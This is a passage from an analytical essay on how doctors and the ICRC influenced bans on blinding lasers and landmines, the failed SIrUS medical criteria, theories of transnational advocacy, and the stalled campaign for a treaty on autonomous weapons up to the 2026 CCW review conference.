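The doctors answered with casualty figures. Coupland noted that a rifle kills only about a quarter of the people it wounds, and the ICRC estimated that 60 per cent of war casualties survive and recover fully. So most soldiers blinded by a laser instead of shot would have survived the bullet and kept their sight. Soldiers might also be both blinded and shot. An attacker could not tell from a distance whether the beam had worked, so he would probably shoot as well, at someone who could no longer take cover. The ICRC replied to the contradiction Parks had raised by saying that the law often depends on intent. It forbids attacks on civilians but accepts that some will die in attacks on military targets.

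Carnahan (1996), in *Unnecessary Suffering, the Red Cross and Tactical Laser Weapons*, still thought the ICRC was wrong about the law. A former US Air Force lawyer, he argued that if an army can gain a military advantage only by causing a certain injury, the suffering is necessary. He wrote that the ICRC had never before publicly denounced a specific method of warfare as illegal. He warned that the denunciation could compromise its work as a neutral monitor of prisoner-of-war trials, since it would already have taken a side against a prisoner accused of using a laser. Campaign groups such as Physicians for Social Responsibility (PSR), which also supported the ban, had no such monitoring role.

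### The Americans change their minds

In January 1995 the United States was the only country opposed to any protocol on blinding lasers. Because the protocol would be part of the CCW, one objection could block it. The ICRC had been sending governments an eight-page brochure whose cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. In April the World Medical Association called blinding lasers one of the biggest public health issues in the world, although they had injured hardly anyone.

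The prospect of real weapons did more to change minds. That spring Norinco, a Chinese company, offered a portable laser at an arms fair with a leaflet advertising its ability to "injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes. An American company was about to produce a rifle-mounted laser that could blind people up to a kilometre away. In May, Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser programmes, some dormant. It also reported that the United States had sent two laser systems, Stingray and Dazer, to the Gulf War but not used them. Senator Patrick Leahy and two congressmen had already asked the administration to support a ban. In July, 51 members of Congress made the same request.

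On 1 September, three weeks before the CCW's review conference opened in Vienna, Defense Secretary William Perry announced that the United States would support a ban on lasers designed to blind permanently. Doswald-Beck credits the Human Rights Watch report, the press comment that followed and further approaches by the ICRC with prompting the Pentagon to review its position. The Pentagon gave a more self-interested reason when it cancelled the rifle-mounted laser in October, saying it wanted to stop a dangerous new weapon from spreading. Matthew Meselson had made a similar argument to Kissinger about germ weapons. Doctors had described the injury, but lawyers, legislators and arms salesmen did more to change the American position.

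### What the Vienna protocol left out

The conference adopted the protocol on 13 October 1995, after four half-day sessions on the subject. The ICRC had proposed a rule against blinding as a method of warfare, whatever the weapon, but several governments would not ban an injury without naming the weapon that caused it. The adopted text bans the use and transfer of laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind the naked eye permanently, including an eye behind glasses or contact lenses. France took "specifically" to mean "exclusively", which would have exempted any laser with a second purpose. At the ICRC's urging, the delegates added that the ban applies even if blinding is only one of the weapon's combat functions.

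The protocol does not ban production. Ten states wanted a production ban, but four objected that it would require inspections. The protocol does not cover lasers designed only to dazzle, although the ICRC had warned that a beam strong enough to dazzle in daylight would blind. It also permits incidental blinding by other military lasers, including those aimed at optical equipment. This is a large gap, because a beam aimed at binoculars passes through them into the user's eyes. Doswald-Beck argues that nobody could call such an injury incidental, but a government that wanted to keep its anti-optics lasers might disagree.

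Doctors also advised on the definition of blindness. Some delegations wanted a figure on the Snellen scale, which eye doctors use to measure sharpness of vision. A person with 20/200 vision can see at 20 feet only what someone with normal sight sees at 200. Professor Marshall, an eye specialist whom the ICRC brought to Vienna, explained that the scale was better suited to cataracts, which blur vision, than to laser injuries, which destroy parts of the retina. He recommended describing the loss of vision instead. The delegates added a description but kept the 20/200 figure because they thought they would need a number to establish a violation. One delegation said its weapons designers needed it too.

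The protocol took effect on 30 July 1998. In a statement reprinted in the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998), the ICRC said that blinding lasers were the first weapon since the exploding bullets of 1868 to be banned before being deployed on the battlefield. This is nearly right, but Britain had fitted some warships with lasers meant to dazzle pilots in the early 1980s. *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995) also reports that an American soldier in Kuwait lost his sight in 1991 after a flash from an Iraqi bunker while he was looking through a rangefinder. The ICRC counted him among the first known victims of a blinding laser weapon, though the beam may have come from an ordinary rangefinder.

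### Four thresholds for any weapon

In 1996, after the Vienna conference, Coupland proposed nine medical limits. A group of experts in medicine, law and weapons reduced them to four, which the ICRC published in September 1997 as the SIrUS Project, short for "superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering".

The ICRC's database now held records of 26,636 wounded people. *Towards a Determination of Which Weapons Cause "Superfluous Injury or Unnecessary Suffering"* (Coupland, 1998) used these records and military statistics to establish the effects of ordinary bullets, shells and grenades. The group then proposed that a weapon should count as causing unnecessary suffering if its design predictably has worse effects by any one of four criteria. Buried anti-personnel mines meet three of them.

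| Criterion | Bullets and fragments | Buried anti-personnel mines |
|---|---|---|
| A specific disease, abnormal physical or mental state, permanent disability or disfigurement | No specific effect | Met: loss of a foot or leg |
| More than 25% die in the field, or more than 5% in hospital | 18–22% in the field; 4.0% (fragments) and 4.6% (bullets) in hospital | Met: 6.2% in hospital |
| Grade 3 wounds, the largest on the Red Cross scale | 8.3% of fragment wounds and 9.9% of bullet wounds | Met: the blast tears off the foot or leg |
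| No well-recognised and proven treatment | Treatable | Not met |

The death rate is the weakest part of the case against mines. It is based on only 55 deaths among 890 patients who lost limbs, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 4.6 to 7.8 per cent. The same calculation for bullets gives 3.8 to 5.4 per cent, so the ranges overlap and both include the 5 per cent limit. Coupland's 1996 limit was 7 per cent, which mines would not have exceeded. The rate depends on the hospital as well as the weapon.

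The other two criteria separate mines from bullets more clearly, since a buried mine is designed to destroy a foot, while a bullet may hit any part of the body. But the group had excluded these mines from its definition of ordinary weapons before setting the limits. Armies had used them for decades, and an officer who considered them ordinary could reasonably object that the test was circular.

### Half the equation

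In October 1998 the World Medical Association asked its members to endorse the project's four criteria, and by April 1999 thirteen national medical associations had done so.

Government experts discussed the project in May 1999 and January 2001. The most damaging objection was that the criteria left out military need, the same objection that had defeated the surgeons over mines. McClelland (2003), the British Army lawyer who reviewed new land weapons, called the criteria "only half the equation" in *The review of weapons in accordance with Article 36*. Coupland had partly conceded the point in his own paper. An anti-tank weapon has to be destructive enough to stop a tank, and it may kill so many of the crew that it fails the mortality test. Coupland wrote that the limit could not apply to such weapons because armies needed them. Governments could then claim the same exemption for other weapons.

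Parks, who had defended blinding lasers in 1988, also represented the United States in these discussions. In *Annual Report on International Efforts to Prohibit Military Small Arms* (2001), he accused the ICRC of trying to take decisions about the legality of weapons away from governments. He also thought its medicine and science were poor. His distrust came from a dispute in 1998, when the ICRC challenged a heavy armour-piercing round as an illegal exploding bullet. The four countries that made the round, including the United States, insisted on new tests, which Parks says refuted the ICRC's claim.

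Coupland replied that doctors were explaining what weapons do, not making moral or legal judgements, and that others could apply the law. This is hard to reconcile with the proposal that weapons meeting the criteria should count as causing unnecessary suffering. In 1999 the ICRC moved closer to its critics, suggesting that governments should first establish whether a weapon meets any of the criteria, then weigh its military usefulness and ask whether a lawful alternative would do the same job.

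Even so, the experts in 2001 did not broadly accept the proposals, as Coupland and two lawyers acknowledge in *New wars, new weapons?* (Daoust, Coupland and Ishoey, 2002). Parks reported in August 2001 that the ICRC had "reallocated its priorities" and let the project die.

The SIrUS project did revive interest in legal reviews of new weapons, according to McClelland. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges states to carry out these reviews, but few had set up a procedure for doing so. The ICRC followed the 2001 meeting with *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons*. Daoust and colleagues name nine countries with review mechanisms. Sweden's committee, founded in 1974, includes medical experts, though it cannot stop production. Doctors can therefore contribute evidence, but the government that wants the weapon judges that evidence.

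### Why the laser ban passed

Governments knew what they would give up under the laser protocol. It banned a weapon that almost no army had, and the Americans, British and French made sure that it still allowed their rangefinders and targeting lasers. Governments accepted a medical threshold, 20/200 vision, because it defined one injury from one kind of weapon.

It was unclear how many weapons the SIrUS criteria would rule out. Coupland's data showed that 19 of 102 burn patients had died in hospital, so weapons that burn people would fail the mortality test, although the CCW restricts incendiary weapons without banning them. He also wrote that three of the four criteria would apply to nuclear weapons, but left that subject to others. The nuclear powers had just spent several years persuading the World Court not to declare their arsenals illegal in all circumstances, so they were unlikely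 to accept a medical test that would make them illegal.

The laser negotiators also did not have to agree on a reason for the ban. Some governments thought blinding was already illegal, while the United States thought it lawful but wanted to stop the weapon spreading. Both sides could vote for the same text. SIrUS required governments to agree on the principle itself, which they had failed to do since 1868.

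The timing helped too. In 1986 governments ignored the laser because they did not believe in it. By 1995 two companies had products to sell, but no army yet relied on them in its training or tactics. A few years later, generals might have defended lasers as they defended mines. The conference was also failing to agree on mines, its main business, and may have welcomed a subject on which it could agree.

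The case for banning weapons before they cause mass harm therefore has one good example, the ban on blinding lasers, but it was an easy case. Doctors could predict the injury confidently from the physics of the eye, and the ICRC itself argued that armies would lose no important capability. Armies have not blinded soldiers with lasers on any large scale since, but they might have refrained even without the protocol. The ban has also never faced the pressure that led five of Russia's neighbours to leave the mine treaty.

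## What gave the doctors leverage

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) won a ban on blinding lasers with evidence from hardly any patients. Two years later, governments rejected its four medical criteria for all weapons, although these were based on the records of thousands of patients. The amount of medical evidence alone therefore explains little of the doctors' leverage. Nine conditions may have helped them, and each campaign had a different combination of these.

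| Condition | Test ban, 1963 | Soviet test halt and missile treaty, 1985–87 | Nuclear ban treaty, 2017 | Biological and chemical treaties, 1972 and 1993 | Mine ban, 1997 | Laser ban, 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority over consequences | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evidence nobody else held | Yes, baby teeth | No | No | Yes, on Iraq's gas victims | Yes, hospital records | Partly, expert predictions |
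| No stake in the outcome | Yes | Disputed, because of the Soviet members | Yes | Mostly, though some doctors made such weapons | Yes | Yes |
| Colleagues on the opposing side | No | Yes | Yes, with little influence | No | No | No |
| Access to leaders | Little | In Moscow | Friendly governments | Through Meselson, a biologist | Through the ICRC and Canada | Through the ICRC |
| Power to refuse cooperation | No | Hospital beds | No | Little | No | No |
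| Simple demand | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes for biological, less so for chemical | Yes | Yes |
| Forum without a veto | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Low military cost | Yes, underground tests went on | Not for the test halt | Only for states without the weapons | Yes for biological, by about 1990 for chemical | Yes for most signatories | Yes |
| Doctors' influence | Modest | Modest | Large on the text, none on the nuclear powers | Small on the texts, large in proving use | Large | Moderate |

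Six cases are too few to isolate which of the nine conditions mattered, and several of the entries are matters of judgement, but some patterns are clear. Doctors spoke with authority about injuries in all six cases, including the four medical criteria. That authority got them a hearing, but it cannot explain why some cases ended in a treaty and others did not. A simple demand was almost as common. The four criteria lacked one because they would have applied to an unknown number of unnamed weapons.

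The results more closely match how much military value governments would have given up. The governments that accepted the bans of 1963, 1972, 1995 and 1997 mostly gave up things they thought they could do without. The United States wanted new warheads in 1985, so it did not join the Soviet test halt. The nuclear-armed states refused to attend the talks on the 2017 treaty.

Only the mine ban and the nuclear ban were negotiated in forums where no state had a veto. The laser ban passed under a consensus rule because the United States, the last objector, had changed its position. The 1963 treaty needed agreement only from the three governments that negotiated it. A forum without a veto is therefore useful mainly when powerful governments still object.

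The doctors also did better when they or a close ally could speak directly to decision-makers. ICRC staff sat in on the mine and laser talks and proposed wording. Yevgeny Chazov treated Soviet leaders, and Matthew Meselson had known Henry Kissinger at Harvard. The political system mattered too. Few outsiders could reach the Soviet leadership, but a proposal Gorbachev liked could become policy within weeks. In Washington anyone could lobby, but six years passed between the House of Representatives' vote against most nuclear tests and the law that halted them.

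Having colleagues on the opposing side mattered for the doctors only in the 1980s, and other professions had them too. The US National Academy of Sciences set up an arms control committee in 1980, and the Soviet academy had a counterpart led by Evgeny Velikhov, the physicist who later got American seismic stations into Kazakhstan.

Doctors rarely refused to cooperate, although refusal was the closest they came to coercion. American hospitals could refuse to pledge beds to the Pentagon because the Pentagon had asked in advance. A surgeon with a wounded soldier on the table cannot refuse, because that would punish the patient. Medical ethics rule out most of the strikes and boycotts that other occupations can threaten.

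The ICRC's role makes it hard to draw conclusions about doctors in general. In its work on the mine ban and the laser ban, it drew on war hospitals, lawyers, a place at the talks and a long reputation for neutrality. No national medical association has all of these. Outside the campaigns in which the ICRC was central, the doctors' best result is the wording of a nuclear treaty that no nuclear-armed state has joined.

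### Experts on injury, laymen on weapons

The doctors who influenced the rules for weapons were only partly a non-technical group. They were laymen about weapons, and Physicians for Social Responsibility (PSR) had to borrow its war scenario from Congress. But they were experts on injury, and knew far more than generals did about what a burn does to a body or how many patients a doctor can see in a day.

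The doctors tended to win arguments that depended on medical knowledge, such as whether Iraq had used gas or whether anyone can control the dose of a drug in an aerosol. Other arguments required expertise from outside medicine: a retired brigadier's on the military value of mines, physicists' on verifying a test ban, and chemical companies' on inspecting factories. The doctors found no expert on nuclear deterrence whom both sides would accept.

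In his 1998 editorial *Anti-Personnel Landmines*, Stewart, a Canadian professor of emergency medicine, gave a different reason for the profession's standing. He told his colleagues that the public would listen to them because they had "been there" to treat the victims of disasters and wars. This was true of the ICRC's surgeons, but almost none of the doctors who campaigned against nuclear war had treated anyone injured by an atomic bomb. They relied instead on the trust that patients give doctors for other reasons.

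Weapons expertise might not have helped the doctors much anyway. According to *Unarmed Forces*, a Physics Today review of a book on the scientists who campaigned against the arms race, officials in both superpowers tended to dismiss these scientists as "amateurs". Yet one of them, Andrei Sakharov, had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb. The officials were defending their right to make policy, and they could use the same word against a doctor or a physicist.

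The law of war also gives laymen a basis for objecting to weapons. Stewart points to the Martens clause, which governments adopted at The Hague in 1899. Under the clause, where no treaty applies, people remain protected by principles derived from custom, humanity and "the dictates of public conscience". Doctors are specially qualified to say whether a wound causes unnecessary suffering, but anybody can contribute to public conscience. The landmine campaign owed more to public conscience than to the rule on suffering.

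### Expert communities and campaign networks

Political scientists have two main explanations of how people outside government influence agreements between states. One focuses on experts whom governments consult, and the other on campaigners who pressure governments.

The explanation based on expertise comes from Haas (1992), whose *Introduction* opens a set of studies on how states coordinate policy. He defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge relevant to policy. Its members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a practical project. They gain influence, often after a crisis, when leaders do not understand a problem well enough to know their own interests. The experts then explain causes, rule out some options and help draft policies. Their influence lasts if they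 get posts in ministries and international agencies.

The eye specialists and engineers whom the ICRC gathered before the Vienna conference fit this description well, because they explained a weapon that most governments did not yet understand. The consultants who estimated anthrax casualties for the World Health Organization (WHO) fit it too. The medical profession as a whole does not, because Haas argues that members of a profession share methods and knowledge but not a common view of what policy should be. Doctors disagreed about weapons. For example, Harry Gilchrist defended gas as humane, and Shiro Ishii made germ weapons.

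Haas also has a test for distinguishing epistemic communities from interest groups: an epistemic community would withdraw from a debate if new evidence undermined its beliefs about cause and effect. A study of whaling that he introduces similarly distinguishes between the scientists who studied whales, the industry's managers and the environmental lobby. International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW) would probably fail the test, because it will surely go on campaigning even if the UN's panel on nuclear war finds that a regional war would not cause a global famine. That would be reasonable, since the WHO's argument about a single bomb would still hold. But because its commitment to abolition does not depend on one finding, IPPNW is a campaign group with expert members.

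Haas's theory works least well for nuclear war, because the doctors were reducing an uncertainty that leaders no longer had. The Politburo had accepted since the 1970s that nobody could win a nuclear war. Leaders were less sure how to manage the danger, and they got advice on that from other experts. *The emergence of cooperation*, Emanuel Adler's paper in the same set of studies, argues that an American epistemic community played a key part in creating the idea and practice of nuclear arms control. No nuclear war had taken place, so leaders relied on specialists' theories and models. PSR also had a model, but it described what would happen if deterrence failed, while the specialists were advising governments on how to keep it from failing.

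Haas is cautious about how much experts can do. He notes that studies of American science policy had found that scientists had only slight and passing influence, and that politics tends to settle a question when the experts are split. His contributors disagreed about whether uncertain leaders defer to credible advice or only to advice that serves aims they already have. Richard Nixon's decision on toxins supports the second view, since the part of Meselson's paper that reportedly moved him was about Nixon's own credibility.

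The other explanation focuses on campaigners. *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), by Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink, describes transnational advocacy networks, in which activists in several countries share values and constantly exchange information. Keck and Sikkink found that these networks are especially effective on bodily harm to vulnerable people when the chain from cause to injury is short and clear. Mines and lasers meet this condition. Fallout met it only partly, because people could easily follow strontium from the rain to a child's tooth, but its link to cancer was statistical.

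Keck and Sikkink also describe a "boomerang", in which campaigners who cannot move their own government find allies abroad to press it. Lown tried something like this when he urged Moscow to halt nuclear tests, but it did not move Washington. American groups in the landmine campaign tried it through Canada. The United States did not join the treaty they helped to win, but the treaty added to the pressure on Washington not to use its mines.

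Richard Price applied similar ideas to mines in *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998). He argued that campaigners "grafted" the new ban onto older ones, so that mines came to seem like poison gas, and that they reversed the burden of proof, so that governments had to justify keeping a weapon. Price's (2003) review of the wider literature, *Transnational Civil Society and Advocacy in World Politics*, again stressed that a cause benefits when it can be linked to an existing norm. The doctors' cases partly support him. Austria's "legal gap" argument for the nuclear ban also used grafting. But grafting can persuade the public and still fail in law, as it did over mines in Vienna. The burden of proof also shifted back once governments thought they had a good justification, as Russia's neighbours did in 2025.

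Krause (2014), in *Transnational civil society activism and international security politics*, names four factors in success: uncertainty about policy, the chance to reframe the issue, strategic partnerships and significant resources. Resources are easy to overlook, but the ICRC could describe mine injuries because it was already paying for hospitals. A group of volunteers could not have afforded to gather that evidence.

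Carpenter, a political scientist who studies these campaigns, discusses work by Denise Garcia in a post for the blog Duck of Minerva. Carpenter notes that most advocacy groups try to enforce existing rules, whereas disarmament groups create new ones, often by keeping states that would veto them out of the negotiations. They then count on stigma to influence the absent states. As one activist told Garcia, "They may not join the treaty, but the treaty will join them." This was partly true of the United States and mines for about thirty years, but it has not yet been true of any nuclear-armed state and its nuclear weapons. The difference suggests that stigma restrains a government most when it does not badly need the weapon.

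### The case that states ban what they can spare

A sceptic can explain most of the table with its row on military cost. States give up weapons that they do not need, cannot use well or fear in other people's hands. This was true of exploding bullets in 1868, germ weapons under Nixon, chemical weapons once both superpowers had decided to destroy most of theirs, and lasers that no army yet depended on. The 1925 treaty still let its members keep gas for retaliation, and the 1963 treaty still let them test underground. The states that joined the nuclear ban had no nuclear weapons.

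States also tend to ban a technology rather than a type of injury, which leaves them free to replace the banned weapon with another. Stewart, who wanted weapons judged by the injuries they cause, complained that armies followed the exploding bullet with high-velocity bullets, whose wounds were far worse than anything the Tsar had imagined. He expected new devices to get round the laser ban in the same way. On the sceptic's view, the doctors supplied public arguments for decisions that generals had already made. No theory of persuasion explains as many cases with as few assumptions, because the sceptic's view also accounts for the failures, from the American refusal to stop testing to the rejection of the four medical criteria, and for the withdrawals from the mine treaty, which came when some governments again thought they needed mines.

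But this argument can easily become circular. If the only evidence that a state could spare a weapon is that it gave the weapon up, nothing could count against the theory. A fair test needs a judgement of the weapon's value made before the ban.

Such a judgement exists for landmines. The military experts the ICRC consulted in 1994 called mines necessary, and mines were no less useful when governments signed the ban in 1997. But enough ministers and retired commanders had changed their minds, after a campaign that included the doctors' figures. The Cold War had ended and the armies with the most to lose stayed out, which explains why governments could accept a ban in the 1990s. However, many other weapons also became easier to give up in those years, and most of them are still legal.

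The Soviet test halt is also hard to reconcile with the theory. Gorbachev kept it up, despite an admitted military disadvantage, while the United States went on testing. In *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista disputes the widespread opinion that IPPNW and Pugwash, a series of conferences for scientists from both blocs, had negligible influence and that the Reagan administration alone deserves credit for ending the Cold War. American pressure does not explain the test halt well, because Reagan's officials never wanted one. Gorbachev's hope of winning over Western opinion made sense only because a large Western antinuclear movement existed. The doctors were one part of that movement, so the case is stronger evidence against the sceptic's view than for the doctors' own influence.

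The laser ban is harder to classify. The Pentagon gave up a weapon that was nearly ready, but the reason it gave was to stop such weapons from spreading, which is what a sceptic of the doctors' influence would expect.

In these cases, doctors made a difference with weapons that armies found useful but could replace, because a minister weighing a modest military loss against a well-documented harm may decide either way. They could not get a state to give up a weapon it thought vital, and states needed little persuading to give up useless ones.

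### Campaigns that left no treaty

All six cases ended in some kind of agreement, so they are a biased sample. Failed campaigns may leave little record because they don't attract the prizes, memoirs and historians that successful ones do. Any condition the six share may be just as common among the failures.

Carpenter (2011), in *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda*, found that campaigners had ignored at least as many comparable weapons as they had got banned. She compared mines and blinding lasers with depleted uranium and autonomous weapons, neither of which had a serious campaign for a new norm at the time. She argues that a few well-connected organisations decide which causes the rest take up. The history of autonomous weapons supports this. According to World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*, a small group of specialists had been calling for a ban since 2004 with almost no response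 from other campaigners until Human Rights Watch took up the subject in 2012. A coalition was campaigning within a few months. Military drones had also become much more familiar in those eight years, so Human Rights Watch's backing was probably not the only reason the coalition formed.

*Explaining the Advocacy Agenda* (2014) reports on focus groups in which people who work in advocacy organisations discussed how they choose causes. They mentioned the person proposing the cause, their own organisation and the political climate, but when they judged particular causes they talked most consistently about the nature of the issue and relations within the network of organisations. Doctors benefited from both, because their issues involved visible injuries, and the ICRC and the founders of the landmine campaign were among the organisations that others followed.

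The campaign against depleted uranium weapons had medical authority and a simple demand, but the harm was less clear, and there is still no treaty. Armies use depleted uranium, a dense metal, in shells that pierce tank armour, and the impact produces a fine dust. Campaigners, some of them doctors, blamed the dust for cancers among Iraqi civilians and Western veterans of the 1991 Gulf War. But cancers have many causes and take years to appear, so the campaign had no distinctive injury to point to, and a UN team that examined sites in Kosovo found no widespread contamination. Tank crews also valued the shells, so a ban would have deprived armies of a useful weapon.

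Medical support does not guarantee that a campaign will gain attention outside the weapons field either. Carpenter's later book, outlined on Duck of Minerva, covers the campaign against circumcising baby boys. Health workers have opposed the practice for years alongside families and children's rights advocates, but the main human rights organisations have given them little attention. Many other doctors perform the operation, so the profession is divided.

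The closest match to the doctors' famous campaigns is the little-remembered Medical Association for the Prevention of War. It grew out of a letter about the danger of war that a group of British doctors, including the epidemiologist Richard Doll, wrote to The Lancet in January 1951. The association had medical authority and no obvious stake in the outcome, and it sought contact with Soviet doctors almost thirty years before IPPNW did. But it had no Soviet partner of Chazov's rank, and it spent much of its effort on the psychological causes of war, which did not give governments a treaty to sign.

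## The landmine method applied to autonomous weapons

The campaign against autonomous weapons has asked governments for a treaty since 2013, whereas the Medical Association for the Prevention of War never had one to propose. Some of the campaign's founders had already helped to win the landmine ban. About half the world's governments now support a treaty on autonomous weapons or are open to negotiating one, but they have not begun negotiations.

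The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* defines autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. A person still decides to launch the weapon, but its sensors and software determine exactly what it hits, and when. A drone is autonomous if software picks the target after launch, but not if a pilot picks each target on a screen.

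### Landmine campaigners and roboticists

Human Rights Watch called for a ban on autonomous weapons in November 2012, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots opened in London the following April. Its founders included Human Rights Watch, Mines Action Canada, the Nobel Women's Initiative and the British group Article 36. Jody Williams of the landmine campaign chaired the Nobel Women's Initiative, and Article 36's leaders had worked on the cluster munitions ban. Mary Wareham, the new campaign's first coordinator, had worked with Williams on mines in the 1990s. Technical knowledge came mainly from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which roboticists, philosophers and lawyers had set up in 2009. No physicians' organisation was among the founders, whereas Physicians for Human Rights had helped to start the landmine campaign.

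At first the campaign wanted to ban all fully autonomous weapons before armies used them, and it cited the blinding laser protocol as a precedent. Article 36 supplied the phrase "meaningful human control" to describe what a treaty should protect. The campaign's demand has since become more precise, and it now largely matches the ICRC's 2021 recommendation to ban two kinds of autonomous weapon and regulate the rest so that people keep control of them. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) describes the first kind as weapons whose operators cannot predict the outcome, and the second as weapons that deliberately target people. Stop Killer Robots' *ICRC calls for new legal rules to address autonomy in weapons systems* welcomed the recommendation and pointed out that states had adopted no weapons treaty in recent decades without the ICRC's active engagement.

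The campaign took most of its methods from the work on mines. Members publish research, attend the meetings in Geneva and press politicians at home, while the campaign keeps a public list of governments that support a treaty. Unlike the landmine campaign, it also has allies among the people who build the underlying technology. In July 2015 thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control.

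### Talks in Geneva, votes in New York

In November 2013, only seven months after the campaign began, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to discuss autonomous weapons, and they first met on the subject in May 2014. In 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which began work the next year. By 2019 the group had agreed on eleven nonbinding guiding principles, including that the law of war applies to these weapons and that people remain responsible for using them.

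Most governments that spoke at the CCW's review conference in December 2021 wanted more, but the conference agreed only to "intensify" the work. The ICRC described both this outcome and the experts' decisions as missed opportunities. In 2023 the members asked the experts to formulate "elements of an instrument" and to report to the next review conference in late 2026. They did not say whether the instrument would be binding.

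Meanwhile, supporters of a treaty gathered a majority elsewhere. In February 2023, 32 Latin American and Caribbean states called for urgent negotiations, according to an ICRC statement from that year. In October the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president asked governments to conclude a treaty by 2026. Austria and 43 co-sponsors then took a resolution to the General Assembly's disarmament committee, which passed it by 164 votes to 5. According to Breaking Defense, the United States voted for it, Russia voted against it and China abstained. In the resolution, states stressed that the problem was urgent and asked Guterres for a report, but they did not start negotiations. A second resolution led to two days of consultations in New York in May 2025. That November the committee passed a third by 156 votes to 5, and this time the United States voted against it.

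### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. The campaign counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covered these weapons.

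*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) is the most detailed account of how the wording changed during the week, though a partisan one, since Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for such rules. Russia held up the agenda on the Monday. By Thursday evening, square brackets, which mark disputed text, surrounded every operative part of the proposal. On Friday the supporters began to give way. Their protocol became a "framework protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that states would presume to be a protocol, and then simply an instrument with both elements. At about two on Saturday morning, the text still contained the word "negotiate" and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three both were gone.

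The conference told the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. States will decide afterwards whether to make it binding, and a single objection will be enough to prevent that. The Swiss chair, Julien Thöni, and his government called the result a "significant step forward". It is a small step, since the experts could previously draft only elements for an instrument and may now draft a whole one. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) quotes a diplomat from a country that wanted new law, who said the outcome was disappointing but "could have been much worse".

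### What doctors contributed

In March 2019 the BMJ published an article calling for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Ira Helfand, an American physician and a leader of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), wrote it with Emilia Javorsky, also a doctor, and Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. They warned that cheap armed drones could become weapons of mass destruction, because a few people could launch any number of them. They urged health professionals to oppose these weapons, as the profession had opposed others.

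The article probably made little difference. The CCW talks were almost five years old by then, and there is no sign that the article changed any government's position. It contained no new medical evidence, only a forecast about engineering and military tactics, which Tegmark was better qualified to make than the two doctors.

Better medical evidence might not have helped, because autonomy is a way of choosing a victim and produces no particular injury. A surgeon removing fragments from a soldier's leg would find the same wound whether a pilot or a program had aimed the drone. The rule against unnecessary suffering, which gave doctors their place in earlier negotiations, is therefore of little use against autonomous weapons. The relevant law requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to weigh the harm they expect to civilians. Doctors have a professional interest in the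 part that protects medical staff and soldiers too badly wounded to fight. A machine would have to recognise both, but whether it could is a question for engineers. Among organisations with medical roots, the ICRC has had the most influence on the talks, and it has relied mainly on its lawyers and technical advisers.

### Why the method has not produced a treaty

A landmine is a physical object, so delegates could agree on most of its definition and argue about one word. Autonomy is harder to define because it is something a weapon does, and many weapons do it only some of the time. A broad definition covers the naval guns, in use since about 1980, that fire automatically at incoming missiles. It arguably covers landmines too, since nobody decides whom a mine will injure. China uses a very narrow definition, which by Breaking Defense's account includes only weapons that have no human oversight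 and that nobody can switch off after launch. That lets China support a ban that would leave out nearly every weapon an army might want.

Campaigners reply that negotiations settle definitions, as they did for mines, and that the ICRC's two categories would leave missile defences legal. This answers the objection about ships' guns well, but verification remains a problem. A government can count its mines and blow them up in front of witnesses, whereas a drone that needs a pilot's approval for each attack one day may need none the next, after a software update. A treaty would also miss much of what worries its supporters. Nicole van Rooijen, who directs Stop Killer Robots, has pointed to AI "in the targeting cycle", which includes software that suggests targets to officers. If an officer approves each target, however hastily, the weapon is not autonomous.

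Armies also want these weapons more than they wanted mines. In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, and a drone that can finish its attack without a link is much harder to stop. Software can also react to a missile faster than a crew can, and it lets a small army operate more weapons than it has people to steer them. In the 1990s a retired brigadier could argue from fifty years of battles that mines had rarely mattered, but few officers would now say this about autonomy. Some defenders also argue that autonomous weapons would be more humane. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that a robot might obey the law of war better than a frightened or vengeful soldier, and the United States told the CCW in 2018 that autonomy could reduce civilian casualties. Supporters of gas and blinding lasers made similar claims. The claim about autonomy could prove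 true of some weapons in some conditions, but armies have published almost no data that would test it.

The consensus rule allowed these objections to block a treaty in Geneva, but supporters also had large majorities in the General Assembly and could have asked it to start negotiations, as it did on nuclear weapons in 2016. They waited because they wanted the main military powers to take part.

The campaign against autonomous weapons also had almost no victims to point to for most of the period, whereas the landmine campaign had photographs of amputees. It had to use fiction instead. In November 2017, when government experts were meeting in Geneva, the Future of Life Institute released *Slaughterbots*, a short film about tiny drones that murder students and politicians. In 2021 a UN panel reported that armed drones able to attack without a data link had "hunted down" retreating fighters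 in Libya the year before, but it did not establish that the drones had selected people by themselves or that anyone had died.

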